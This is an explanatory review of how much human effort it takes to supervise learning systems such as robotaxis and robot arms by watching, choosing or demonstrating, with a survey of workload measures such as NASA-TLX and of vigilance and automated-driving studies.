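# The human effort of watching, choosing and demonstrating when supervising learning systems

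## Watching, choosing and demonstrating as ways to supervise a learning system

A person supervises a learning system, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, by watching, answering, correcting or demonstrating while it carries out its task. The person is called the supervisor and the machine the learner. Supervision prevents failures and supplies data for improving the learner's behaviour. Most supervision takes one of three forms. In monitoring, the supervisor watches the learner act, ready to step in, and gives no other input. In selecting, the supervisor picks one of a small set of actions that the learner proposes. In demonstrating, the supervisor produces a full example of the desired behaviour. These forms differ in the demands they place on the supervisor and the information they give the learner, and designers have to trade one against the other.

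### One blocked lane

A self-driving car might approach roadworks on a street with two lanes in its direction. Cones stand at an odd angle where the lanes divide and could be closing either lane. The car can pass them on the left or the right, but the right-hand path ends at a trench.

Suppose a safety driver sits behind the wheel. The driver has to see the cones and work out what the car is about to do. The second task is harder because the plan is inside the software and shows only in the car's speed and its first few degrees of steering. The driver also has to judge whether enough road remains to let the car carry on a little longer. If the car moves left, the driver does nothing. If it drifts right, the driver takes over by braking or steering, brings the car round the cones and hands control back. The learner therefore receives either no intervention or a takeover, but the driver has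 given the same attention to every uneventful kilometre before the cones.

If the car has no driver, it stops short of the cones and sends a remote worker a request, together with the two paths. The worker was looking at something else a moment earlier and has to work out the scene from scratch. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company's remote staff see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects, and they can rewind the feeds. One of Waymo's example requests is also about which lane the cones close. The worker compares the two paths and clicks on the left one, so the learner receives one choice.

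Several companies run their fleets in roughly this way, with a person choosing among options the vehicle proposes. Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) describes a robotaxi that stops, having already computed several solutions, and needs a person to choose one. The company wants this exchange to take seconds. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies set out what their remote staff may do. According to Motional's letter, the agent approves the car's proposed plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. Some companies' remote staff may do more than choose. Waymo's agents may also propose their own path, and Tesla's may, as a last resort, drive the car directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

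In the third arrangement, a driver takes the wheel before the cones and drives the car past them, choosing the route and making every small adjustment in real time. If this takes twelve seconds and the car logs ten records a second, the learner receives 120 pairs of a state (the sensor readings) and an action (the driver's use of the wheel and pedals). A drive that covers the whole manoeuvre is a demonstration. A takeover produces the same kind of record, but it starts wherever the learner had got to, often somewhere a good driver would never have been.

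### Ratings and corrections

Two further kinds of input lie between these. A rating is a score that the supervisor gives to behaviour. For example, if the car passes on the left but brushes a cone, the supervisor might press a button marked "bad". The supervisor watches, as in monitoring, but must also judge what happened. The score doesn't show the learner what would have been better. A correction changes part of the behaviour and leaves the rest as it was. For example, the supervisor might drag the left-hand path half a metre further from the cones but keep its speed and end point. This takes more effort than a click, because the supervisor must know which way to move the path and how far, but less than driving the whole stretch.

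In a preference query, the supervisor is shown two or more behaviours and says which is best. This resembles selecting, but the answer need not determine what the car does next. The supervisor may compare two video clips at a desk a week later.

Human teachers combine all of these kinds of input. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) describes a tennis coach who demonstrates a stroke, shows how the pupil's own attempt could have gone better, asks for a slightly different angle, and occasionally offers praise. These inputs also require different skills. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) notes that people who evaluate need to understand the goal of a task but need not be able to perform it. Ratings can be hard to match to specific actions when the machine acts faster than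 a person can react. Supervisors' standards also rise as the learner improves, so they may praise a manoeuvre in the first week and complain about it in the fourth.

### How each input changes the learner

A learner acts by a policy, its rule for turning observations into actions. The car's policy takes in camera images and returns steering and speed. The most direct way to improve a policy is imitation, in which software adjusts the policy until it returns roughly the recorded actions for the recorded states. Waytowich and colleagues cite a system that learned to steer from a front-facing camera after about a hundred hours of human driving.

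Demonstrations record good driving, so when the learned policy makes a small error, the car reaches states that the demonstrator never visited. The policy has no examples to follow there, and it errs more. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning* that, for this reason, the number of demonstrations required for expert performance can grow with the square of the task's length. The DAgger method lets the learner drive and has the expert supply the right action for each state it reaches. The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to the task's length, but the expert must label every state, which on a moving car means turning a steering wheel that has no effect.

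Takeovers offer a way around both problems. In the method that Spencer and colleagues propose, the expert watches and takes over only when necessary, and the software sorts the record by timing. The learner's actions count as good enough while the expert doesn't intervene and as bad just before a takeover, and the expert's recovery provides actions to copy. If the driver is watching and doesn't take over as the car passes the cones, this shows that the driver saw no need to step in, but not that the car took the best path.

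A reward function scores behaviour by how well it matches what the supervisor wants, so a drive that passes the cones with room to spare scores higher than one that ends in the trench. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that writing a reward function by hand is often as hard as solving the task itself. Engineers therefore estimate it from human input, then train the policy, which produces the behaviour, to score well on the estimate. In learning from preferences, software adjusts the reward function until the behaviours people preferred score higher than those they rejected. Engineers can also estimate a reward function from demonstrations, although many different functions will fit the same drive.

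Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching the machine off under one formula by treating each as a choice from a set. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, then

P(the person picks c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options in the set and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. If the left-hand path is worth one unit more than the right-hand one, a supervisor with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. The kinds of input differ in the set. A comparison of two paths has two members, a demonstration has every path the car could drive, and the off switch has two again: stop here, or let the car go on. Leaving the machine on is then a choice like any other, which is why silence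 carries information. The formula has no term for effort, however. A supervisor's tiredness could enter it only as a lower β.

Information gain measures, in bits, how much one answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. A yes/no answer or a choice between two paths provides at most one bit, and a choice among four provides at most two. The learner gains the full bit only if it considered both answers equally likely and the supervisor makes no mistakes. A learner already 90 percent sure of the left-hand path gains about half a bit. A demonstration can provide far more, because it picks out one drive from an enormous number of possible drives. But neighbouring records are very similar, so the learner gains less from 120 records of one street than from one from each of 120 different places.

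### The assumed ranking of effort

Published orderings of human supervision rank interaction or control rather than effort. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites a scale that runs from remote monitoring through remote assistance to remote driving, by rising intensity of interaction. Waytowich and colleagues rank by control: the human has full control in demonstration, shares it with the machine in intervention and leaves it to the machine in evaluation. They expect human involvement to shrink in that order as the policy improves. Writers commonly assume that effort also rises from monitoring through selecting to demonstrating, although effort is harder to observe from outside than interaction or control.

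A person who demonstrates has to perceive, plan and act at the pace of the road. Remote assistance leaves more time to think. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes industry definitions in which remote assistance is "event-driven" and has no real-time requirement, while remote driving means performing the driving task in real time. Selecting also leaves the planning to the machine. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) names lower workload (the mental, physical and time demand on the person) as the main benefit of letting an operator choose among computed paths. However, the car's own perception and planning must still work, because the operator can't choose a good path if the car doesn't offer one. By comparison, monitoring seems to take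 almost no effort, because the operator's hands are idle. The same survey excludes remote monitoring because it gives the operator little means of influencing the car. That is reasonable for a survey of control methods, but it also leaves out the effort of watching.

Some training methods assume that the human's effort lies in intervening. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which trains driving policies with a human mentor on hand, penalises behaviour that triggers a takeover, to reduce the mentor's cognitive load. The penalty measures how much the learner's action disagrees with the human's. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are opposed. Because it applies only to the first step of a takeover, a two-second takeover can incur the same penalty as a two-minute one, and an hour of watching without a takeover incurs none.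 *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) likewise penalises its system for bothering the operator, and the system asks for demonstrations only when it needs them.

Part of the ranking has direct support. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through roadworks by choosing among offered paths, placing waypoints or drawing the path with a mouse. Task load, measured by a workload questionnaire with 20-point scales, averaged 6.06 for choosing, 7.95 for waypoints and 9.74 for drawing. At the default zoom, clearing the site took at least three inputs by choosing, seven by waypoints and ten by drawing, which probably explains much of the difference. The participants had no experience of remote operation. Nobody only watched, and nobody drove with a wheel and pedals, so both ends of the ranking remain hypotheses. Anyone testing them has to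 specify the unit over which effort is measured.

Effort per act is the work required for one takeover, choice or demonstration. The ranking seems most reliable on this measure, since clicking on a path takes less work than driving it. Monitoring is hard to measure this way because watching doesn't divide naturally into separate acts. Even a small act can require a lot of care. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker had supplied incorrect information.

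Effort per hour includes everything the supervisor does while the learner operates, even idle attention. Suppose the car meets one puzzling set of cones an hour, and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to select an option remotely or 30 seconds to demonstrate by driving past. Monitoring takes all 3,600 seconds of the hour, so a second of driving would have to be 120 times as demanding as a second of watching for demonstrating to take as much effort as monitoring. This comparison leaves out the time that people on call spend waiting. It also assumes that the car can recognise when it needs help, because otherwise somebody has to watch it.

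Fleet figures suggest the same conclusion but do not settle it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, and stresses that the agents answer requests and do not monitor continuously. A safety driver, by contrast, watches one car. Staffing figures do not show how hard the agents work, however. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey says that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered, so some of the agents' effort may go into answers the car no longer needs. Estimating their workload would also require knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies declined to tell Markey's office.

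Effort per unit of improvement is the supervisor's work divided by what the learner gains from it, for example minutes of supervision for each percentage-point drop in the failure rate. By this measure, an act that takes more effort can be more efficient. A car may learn from one drive past the cones how much room to leave, when to slow and how to merge back, whereas it learns from a click only that left was better than right. Companies do use the less laborious acts for training. Motional turns reviewed path plans into training data, and unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. But these figures are shares of requests, not counts, and Motional credits better lane-changing and avoidance, so we can't calculate from them how much one answer improved the system. Spencer and colleagues come closer to measuring effort per unit of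 improvement. Their learner acquired collision avoidance from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. That minute covers only the expert's driving, and a full measure would also include the time the expert spent watching the learner drive.

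## How the effort of supervision is measured

After choosing a unit, such as an hour or a takeover, researchers still have to decide what to record within it. Nobody can observe effort directly, so they ask supervisors how hard the work was, time them, count their manual actions, or record bodily signs such as heart rate. Which of two schemes appears to take more effort often depends on the measure used.

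### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Most studies measure effort by asking participants to rate it, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire the US space agency developed in the 1980s for aviation. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 at the main conference on human–computer interaction that measured mental workload, and all but two used NASA-TLX.

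Hart and Staveland developed the NASA-TLX questionnaire from 16 experiments, described in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, in which they collected ratings of ten factors that might make up workload. The final version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Five run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high performance score means that people think they did badly. According to NASA's manual, this order has confused some people.

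The supervisor also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. The total is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" score.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose a safety driver spends an hour watching a car drive itself and another hour demonstrating, and gives these invented answers:

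| Scale | Watching: rating | Watching: weight | Demonstrating: rating | Demonstrating: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 50 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Temporal demand | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 50 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| **Raw score** | **40** | | **42** | |
| **Weighted score** | **55** | | **46** | |

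The two hours are about equal on the raw score, but watching is clearly harder on the weighted score because the driver's low rating for physical demand no longer counts. The problem is worse when comparing kinds of supervision than when comparing two versions of one interface, since NASA's manual calls for a new set of weights for each distinctly different task.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either the raw or the weighted version. Hart's survey of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), found 29 that compared the two. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others still. The raw version is now the common choice, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), because weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. Babaei and colleagues add that the weights have arbitrary limits, because the most important scale's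 share cannot exceed a third of the total weight. If a study reports all six ratings, readers can at least see which scales account for a difference.

The scores are also relative. Hart warns that people adjust their ratings to the range of experiences in the experiment, and doubts that anyone can yet say what score means that workload is too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42. They also cite two groups who scored 12 and 15 while only waiting, and evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

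In one experiment, 98 people typed with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn, for one second each in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People using the hard version needed about twice as many steps per letter, yet their raw effort scores averaged 48, against 52 for the easy version, a difference small enough to be chance. Each person had tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with, so the result is most worrying for studies that give each scheme to a separate group.

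NASA-TLX has no scale for fatigue, which may be the most relevant factor for a supervisor on an eight-hour shift. An earlier version had one, but NASA dropped it as irrelevant to workload.

### Ratings on a single question

Some researchers ask only one question, such as how much mental effort the task took. Answering takes seconds, so they can repeat the question. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, for example, people answer the same question several times during a task.

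Asking supervisors to rate their workload repeatedly during a session helps because workload varies. Let L(t) be the supervisor's workload at time t in a session of length T. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates the peak, which is the maximum of L(t), from the accumulated workload, ∫L(t)dt, and the average, which is the accumulated workload divided by T. A remote worker with 55 quiet minutes and five frantic ones has a low average and a high peak. A single rating at the end mixes these quantities in unknown proportions, but ratings every five minutes make it possible to distinguish them.

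A single question doesn't show whether the difficulty came from mental demands, physical demands or time pressure, and NASA found that single overall ratings varied more from person to person than its weighted total. Asking during the task also interrupts it, which could wake up a bored supervisor and so change what the researcher wants to measure. To avoid this, researchers can show people a video of their session afterwards and stop it after each segment for a rating, as NASA's manual suggests. In two simulations, one of helicopter flight and one of supervisory control, these later ratings correlated highly with ratings given at the time.

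### Reaction time and response time

A secondary task measures how much attention a person has left while supervising. The person presses a button whenever a tone sounds or a light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that supervision is taking up most of the person's attention.

When effort is measured by how quickly a supervisor reacts to a tone, the result depends on the pace of the main task. Suppose a supervisor thinks for five seconds about each choice, then waits while a robot arm carries it out, and reacts to a tone in 0.9 seconds while thinking and 0.4 seconds while waiting. If the arm takes five seconds to move, the average reaction time to randomly timed tones is 0.65 seconds. If it takes 15 seconds, the average falls to about 0.53 seconds, although each choice is just as hard. The slower arm reduces effort per hour, but a researcher who wants to measure effort per choice should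 keep the pace constant or use only the tones that sound while the supervisor is thinking.

The result also depends on which sense the secondary task uses. Babaei and colleagues explain the theory that people have several limited stores of attention, so a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. By the same reasoning, responding to a light would interfere with watching a video feed more than responding to a tone would. Using a light could therefore make monitoring look harder than a supervision scheme that relies less on the eyes.

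Measuring response time, the interval between a request and the answer, gives the supervisor no extra task. Response time includes the time spent understanding the scene, which a count of clicks leaves out. However, a supervisor may answer quickly because the choice is easy or because they are guessing, and a slow response may include time they spent out of the room.

Researchers therefore have to decide which pauses count as work. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews studies in which people correct outlines that software has drawn in images. One study excluded every pause of 20 seconds or more. This rule is sensible for outlining, but it would exclude most of a safety driver's shift, which is spent watching without acting.

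### Physiological signs

Sensors can record the supervisor's heart, eyes, skin and brain throughout a session without interrupting for questions. They suit monitoring, where the supervisor may give no inputs to count for an hour. But heart rate can rise from moving a heavy robot arm as well as from mental strain, and pupils widen in dim light as well as during hard thinking. This makes it difficult to compare watching with demonstrating, because only demonstrating involves much movement. Babaei and colleagues cite work showing that individual measures of workload can be reliable and respond to changes in a task, but still not agree with one another.

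### Inputs, context switches and pay

Counts of clicks or control movements are easy to collect because the software already logs them, but they are a poor measure of effort. Watching produces no inputs, so it registers as no effort at all. The twelve-second drive past the cones, a demonstration, counts as either one input or 120, depending on how it is logged.

More clicks don't always mean more time. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson et al., 2019), 100 full-time workers corrected outlines of objects in photographs. In each round, a worker made up to four clicks on the places where an outline was wrong. Deciding that an outline needed no clicks took about four seconds, and the average time rose with each click up to three. Rounds with four clicks, however, were faster than rounds with three. The researchers' explanation is that a bad outline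 has obvious errors, so a worker can make four clicks quickly, whereas a worker who stops at three has to decide that the outline is good enough. Workers used all four clicks in 70 percent of cases, often on tiny flaws, which fits the idea that clicking was easier than judging whether an outline was good enough.

Designers also count context switches, the changes of control between supervisor and learner. This measure reflects the attention a supervisor needs to understand the situation when taking over, but a handover with a minute's warning counts the same as one with two seconds' warning.

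Measuring effort by pay puts skilled and unskilled time on one scale and includes waiting, so it is the natural measure for an employer. It leaves out strain, since a dull hour and an exhausting one cost the same. Converting time into money also adds uncertainty. In one study that Sporring reviews, correcting a computer's outlines of tumours took up to 48 percent less time than drawing them by hand. The estimated saving was $5.63 per examination, but the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09.

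### Why the measures disagree

Ratings and performance measures disagree partly because of how people cope with harder tasks. Supervisors may try harder, so their ratings rise while speed and accuracy stay the same. Or they may lower their standards, in which case accuracy falls and the ratings don't change. Hart also points out that watching can look undemanding and still produce very high ratings, because people are bored.

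It is also possible that workload is more than one thing. If it were a single thing, good measures of it should rise and fall together. In the typing experiment by Babaei and colleagues, NASA-TLX had a correlation of only 0.23 with a second workload questionnaire, which asks about demands on particular senses and kinds of memory, and of only −0.23 with typing speed. A single experiment with an unusual keyboard can't settle the question, but it is a good reason not to treat a result on one measure as a result about effort in general.

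Suppose a warehouse tries two ways of supervising a robot arm that sorts parcels. Under the first, the arm makes 40 requests in an hour and the supervisor picks an option each time, which takes 15 seconds and one click. Under the second, the supervisor demonstrates six parcels with a joystick, at one minute and 40 stick movements each. The invented results are:

| Measure | Choosing | Demonstrating | Lower effort |
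|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent responding or driving the arm | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Demonstrating |
| Inputs | 40 | 240 | Choosing |
| Raw NASA-TLX | 30 | 50 | Choosing |

Multiplying the questionnaire score by the minutes gives 300 for both schemes, but the product has no clear meaning because of the S-shaped curve. Comparing pay would favour demonstrating even more strongly than comparing time does, because requests can arrive at any moment and the warehouse has to pay someone to be there for the full hour, while the six demonstrations fit into a single short booking. Which scheme is better depends on whether the warehouse can't find enough staff, in which case it should compare paid time, or has staff with sore wrists, in which case it should compare stick movements. It should choose the measure before collecting the data, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that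 favours the scheme it prefers.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of supervision schemes should use the same task and a learner at the same stage of training. As a learner improves, its remaining errors get harder to find. In the study by Benenson and colleagues, the average time per outline rose from 10.8 seconds in the first round to 11.9 in the third, although the outlines were getting better. Results from a late stage can also make a scheme look better than it is. Sporring describes a physician who outlined 933 hearts with a program that learned along the way. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand, but that saving doesn't count the slower work that trained the program.

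Supervisors also need to know what counts as a good result. When Benenson and colleagues asked 30 novices questions such as whether a bottle's handle is part of the bottle, the answers split almost evenly. If a study doesn't give clear rules, the effort it measures includes guessing what the researcher wants.

Participants should next practice using both the interface and the questionnaire. Benenson and colleagues found that workers started slowly when given only written instructions, so they required workers to pass an automated test before the real task. Under NASA's manual, people try out the rating scales after a few tasks, which also gives them a sense of what "low" and "high" mean in this setting.

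If each person tries every scheme, the order should vary between participants so that the effects of practice and tiredness aren't mistaken for differences between the schemes. In one comparison that Sporring reviews, both participants made corrections first and complete drawings second, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the order. An older study compared two training algorithms with ten users and reversed the order for half of them. Users finished in three to four minutes with one algorithm and more than ten with the other, whichever they tried first.

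The number of participants depends on how much ratings vary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study in which everyone tries both schemes needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. Scores in the typing experiment had a standard deviation of about 18. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, s is about 16, and detecting a ten-point difference takes about 20 people. With a separate group for each scheme, it takes about 50 people per group. Babaei and colleagues cite an average of about 20 participants for studies at the conference they reviewed, which is adequate for the first design and hopeless for the second. The formula treats ratings as ordinary numbers, and because of the S-shaped curve they recommend analysing the results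 with tests based on ranks. Researchers do find differences between kinds of supervision: Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, report that mental load differed significantly between ways of teaching a machine.

When everyone tries every scheme, a hard task may affect how people rate the next one. Babaei and colleagues tested this by giving people an easy or a hard memory task before the typing task. The average scores were 49.9 and 50.6, which suggests little effect, but a questionnaire that missed a real difference in typing difficulty might have missed this effect too.

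Sessions must last long enough for fatigue to appear. The typing experiment took 30 to 40 minutes. Researchers who want tired participants use much longer sessions. In *Relationship between the level of mental fatigue induced by a prolonged cognitive task and the degree of balance disturbance* (2026), people worked on a single attention task for 90 minutes before filling in NASA-TLX. A ten-minute trial is likely to favour schemes that tire people slowly, and monitoring is probably one of them.

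Effort figures mean little without a measure of the data's quality. Benenson and colleagues measured quality as the area shared by an outline and a careful hand-drawn one, divided by the total area the two cover. Corrections by clicking reached 84 percent in 34 seconds per object. Drawing polygons by hand, an older method, reached 82 percent in 108 seconds, but that time was estimated from published speeds, not measured with the same workers.

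More accurate training data may still produce a worse learner. Sporring describes five people who outlined structures in microscope images with two tools, taking 0.7 seconds per object with each. The outlines scored 0.72 for accuracy with the first tool and 0.76 with the second. But on new images, the learner trained with the first tool scored 0.51, and the one trained with the second scored 0.42. A study of supervision should therefore also test the learner on new cases after training.

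### What simulated supervisors cannot show

Many researchers test their methods with a program that stands in for a human supervisor. It looks up the right answers in stored data, and the researcher counts a fixed amount of effort for each one. This is a cheap way to count how many answers a learner would need from a supervisor who never errs. In one test that Sporring reviews, a learner that chose image regions by the effort they would likely take to label, as well as by its own uncertainty, reached 95 percent of full performance with 17 percent of the clicks, compared with 34 percent when it chose by uncertainty alone. But no person made those choices under time pressure, so the result is a saving in clicks, not in human time.

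Conventional simulations may also underestimate how many clicks people need. For *RClicks*, Antonov and colleagues (2024) collected 475,544 clicks from real users and found that the way the interface showed the target could bias where people clicked. According to Sporring, simulations based on these clicks needed about 5 to 29 percent more clicks to reach a good outline than conventional simulations did.

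Simulated supervisors usually notice every error as well. For a person who intervenes only when something is wrong,

P(intervention) = P(error) × P(the person notices and acts, given an error).

If a supervisor steps in on 6 percent of parcels, the arm may be making errors on 6 percent and the supervisor catching them all, or the arm may be making errors on 12 percent and the supervisor catching half. The log is the same in both cases. Only an independent check of the parcels the supervisor let pass can distinguish the two cases. A simulation that assumes perfect attention leaves out this problem because its supervisor never misses an error.

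*Synthetic TLX* uses simulated agents to forecast, before anyone attempts a task, the questionnaire scores that people would give it. These forecasts could help designers discard a bad interface early. But designers would need scores from people who had worked an eight-hour shift of watching before they could trust a forecast about such a shift.

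## The effort of watching a system that mostly works

Research disagrees about how much effort monitoring takes. People in automated cars usually report less workload than people who are driving. But psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare but important events, find that watching is tiring and stressful, and that people miss more the longer they do it. Watching a learning system could therefore take almost no effort, or more effort than anything else the system requires of its supervisor.

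### Low ratings in automated cars

De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, averaged the workload that drivers reported in 32 studies. The average was 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed but not its steering. For highly automated driving, in which the car also steers, it was 22.7.

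However, drivers of highly automated cars tend to do other things. In twelve studies, people completed 12 percent more tasks on a display inside the car with cruise control than when driving manually, and 161 percent more in a highly automated car. The average of 22.7 may therefore include many people who were barely monitoring.

Partial automation is a better test, because the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must still watch the road. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, picked out six partial-automation conditions from the 2014 review. In these, drivers reported a workload 13.5 points lower than in manual driving, compared with about 21 points lower for automated driving overall. Most of the studies in the review used simulators, where a missed hazard can't hurt anyone.

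Automation frees some attention, and its effect depends on where that attention goes. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers using automation could be more aware of their surroundings than in manual driving if they were told or motivated to look for objects, but were less aware if they were busy with something else.

### High ratings in the laboratory

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, he had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Under complex conditions it can appear within five minutes, as it did in a study of lifeguards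 that Sharpe and Tyndall cite in *Designing for human attention*.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed ratings, stress reports and measurements of blood flow in the brain, and concluded that vigilance "requires hard mental work and is stressful". Researchers had long thought of vigilance tasks as dull but easy. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts flashed up for a fifth of a second, 20 times a minute. One part in 20 was damaged, with one of its outer dots half a centimetre too far from the centre. The students detected fewer damaged parts as the session went on. Their average workload scores on the NASA-TLX were near the top of the scale, far above those of another group who had sorted playing cards for four minutes.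 The inspectors were also more distressed than the card sorters.

These results conflict with the driving studies less than they appear to, partly because the students' ratings come from a comparison with sorting cards and the drivers' from a comparison with driving. The inspection task also forced the students to watch constantly, since a new part appeared every three seconds and the computer recorded every miss. A driver on a quiet motorway can look away for a few seconds, usually without consequence.

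Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a stronger objection from the psychologist Peter Hancock, that the decrement is a product of experiments that force people to watch something they don't care about. They reply that it also appears in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they mention a study in which people searching mammograms for signs of cancer did not become less sensitive over time. High stakes may protect performance, although mammogram readers, unlike safety drivers, also have a new image to judge each time.

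### What partial automation changes

The most thorough comparison of manual and partly automated driving is by Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. They combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of the studies on real roads. To put different measures on one scale, they divided each difference between the two modes by its standard deviation, so that 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In these results, a positive number means more in manual driving and a negative number means more with automation:

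| What the studies measured | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Workload, ratings by drivers | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Workload, bodily signs | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Workload, mostly reaction times | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 |
| Activities other than driving | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 |

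Supervising the car took about as much mental work as driving it. Drivers tended to rate supervising as easier, though that difference could be chance, while their reactions suggested it was slightly harder. The clearest finding is that drivers looked at the road less and at other things more when supervising. The researchers found no sign that journals had failed to publish contrary results on where drivers looked, but they did find such signs for workload and for other activities. The figure for other activities also depends heavily on three groups in simulators, where the difference was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11, which could be chance.

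The ratings varied more between studies than the other measures of workload did. Drivers rated automation as clearly easier, by 0.58, in the five studies that gave them a side task in both modes, but the difference was only 0.06 in the twelve without one. Automation may make it easier to combine watching with another task. More worryingly, drivers may have made time for the side task by watching less, which they couldn't do while steering.

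Evidence is mixed on whether fatigue raises the effort of watching over time. Three studies found that reactions slowed faster during automated driving, and in one the gap appeared after 40 minutes. Two others found signs that workload fell. Most of the drives lasted less than two hours, so they offer little guidance about a safety driver's full shift.

### Two studies in a Tesla

Two studies on public motorways paired workload ratings with a second measure. Stapel and colleagues had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S near Amsterdam, with and without Autopilot. Half were Tesla owners familiar with Autopilot, and half had never used such a system. During part of each drive, a tone sounded every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button strapped to one finger.

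When the owners supervised instead of driving, their average workload rating fell from 48 to 24 on a busy ring road and from 32 to 10 on a quiet road. Newcomers gave about the same ratings in both modes. Yet across both groups, people reacted to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly when Autopilot was on, which suggests that supervising left them with less attention to spare. This slowing was modest compared with the 240 milliseconds that talking added.

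Vasta and Biondi warn that too little mental work can also slow reactions, because people drift off. Stapel and colleagues argue that this didn't happen here. The drivers didn't report being sleepier with Autopilot, each stretch of automated driving was short, and reactions didn't slow as the session went on. The slowing was also greater on the busy road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet one (13 milliseconds), though this difference could be chance. Boredom should have slowed reactions more on the quiet road. These points make a good case that the owners were working harder than they thought, but the sample is tiny, and the owners were recruited from a Tesla forum, so their liking for the car may have affected their ratings.

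In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) studied nine test drivers who supervised a Tesla for about an hour while following another car. Their average NASA-TLX score was just 19, and both their heart rates and their workload ratings fell over time. For half of the journey they also had to press a button whenever they passed under a bridge, and they did so for 88 percent of bridges. This shows that they were looking up most of the time, but they might still have missed the car drifting towards an exit, which is less conspicuous than a bridge. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so it can't show how much effort Autopilot saved.

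A safety instructor sat beside the driver in both studies. The eye-tracking equipment failed to produce usable data in either study, so we know how hard these drivers said they were working but not where they were looking.

### Low effort or no watching

Low ratings could mean that monitoring is easy, or that people have stopped doing it. There is good evidence that people watch less. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier driving research in which drivers looked at the centre of the road less and became more tired as automation increased. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at a tablet least often when driving manually. Vasta and Biondi also describe an experiment in which glances away from the road lengthened towards the end of automated drives but not manual ones.

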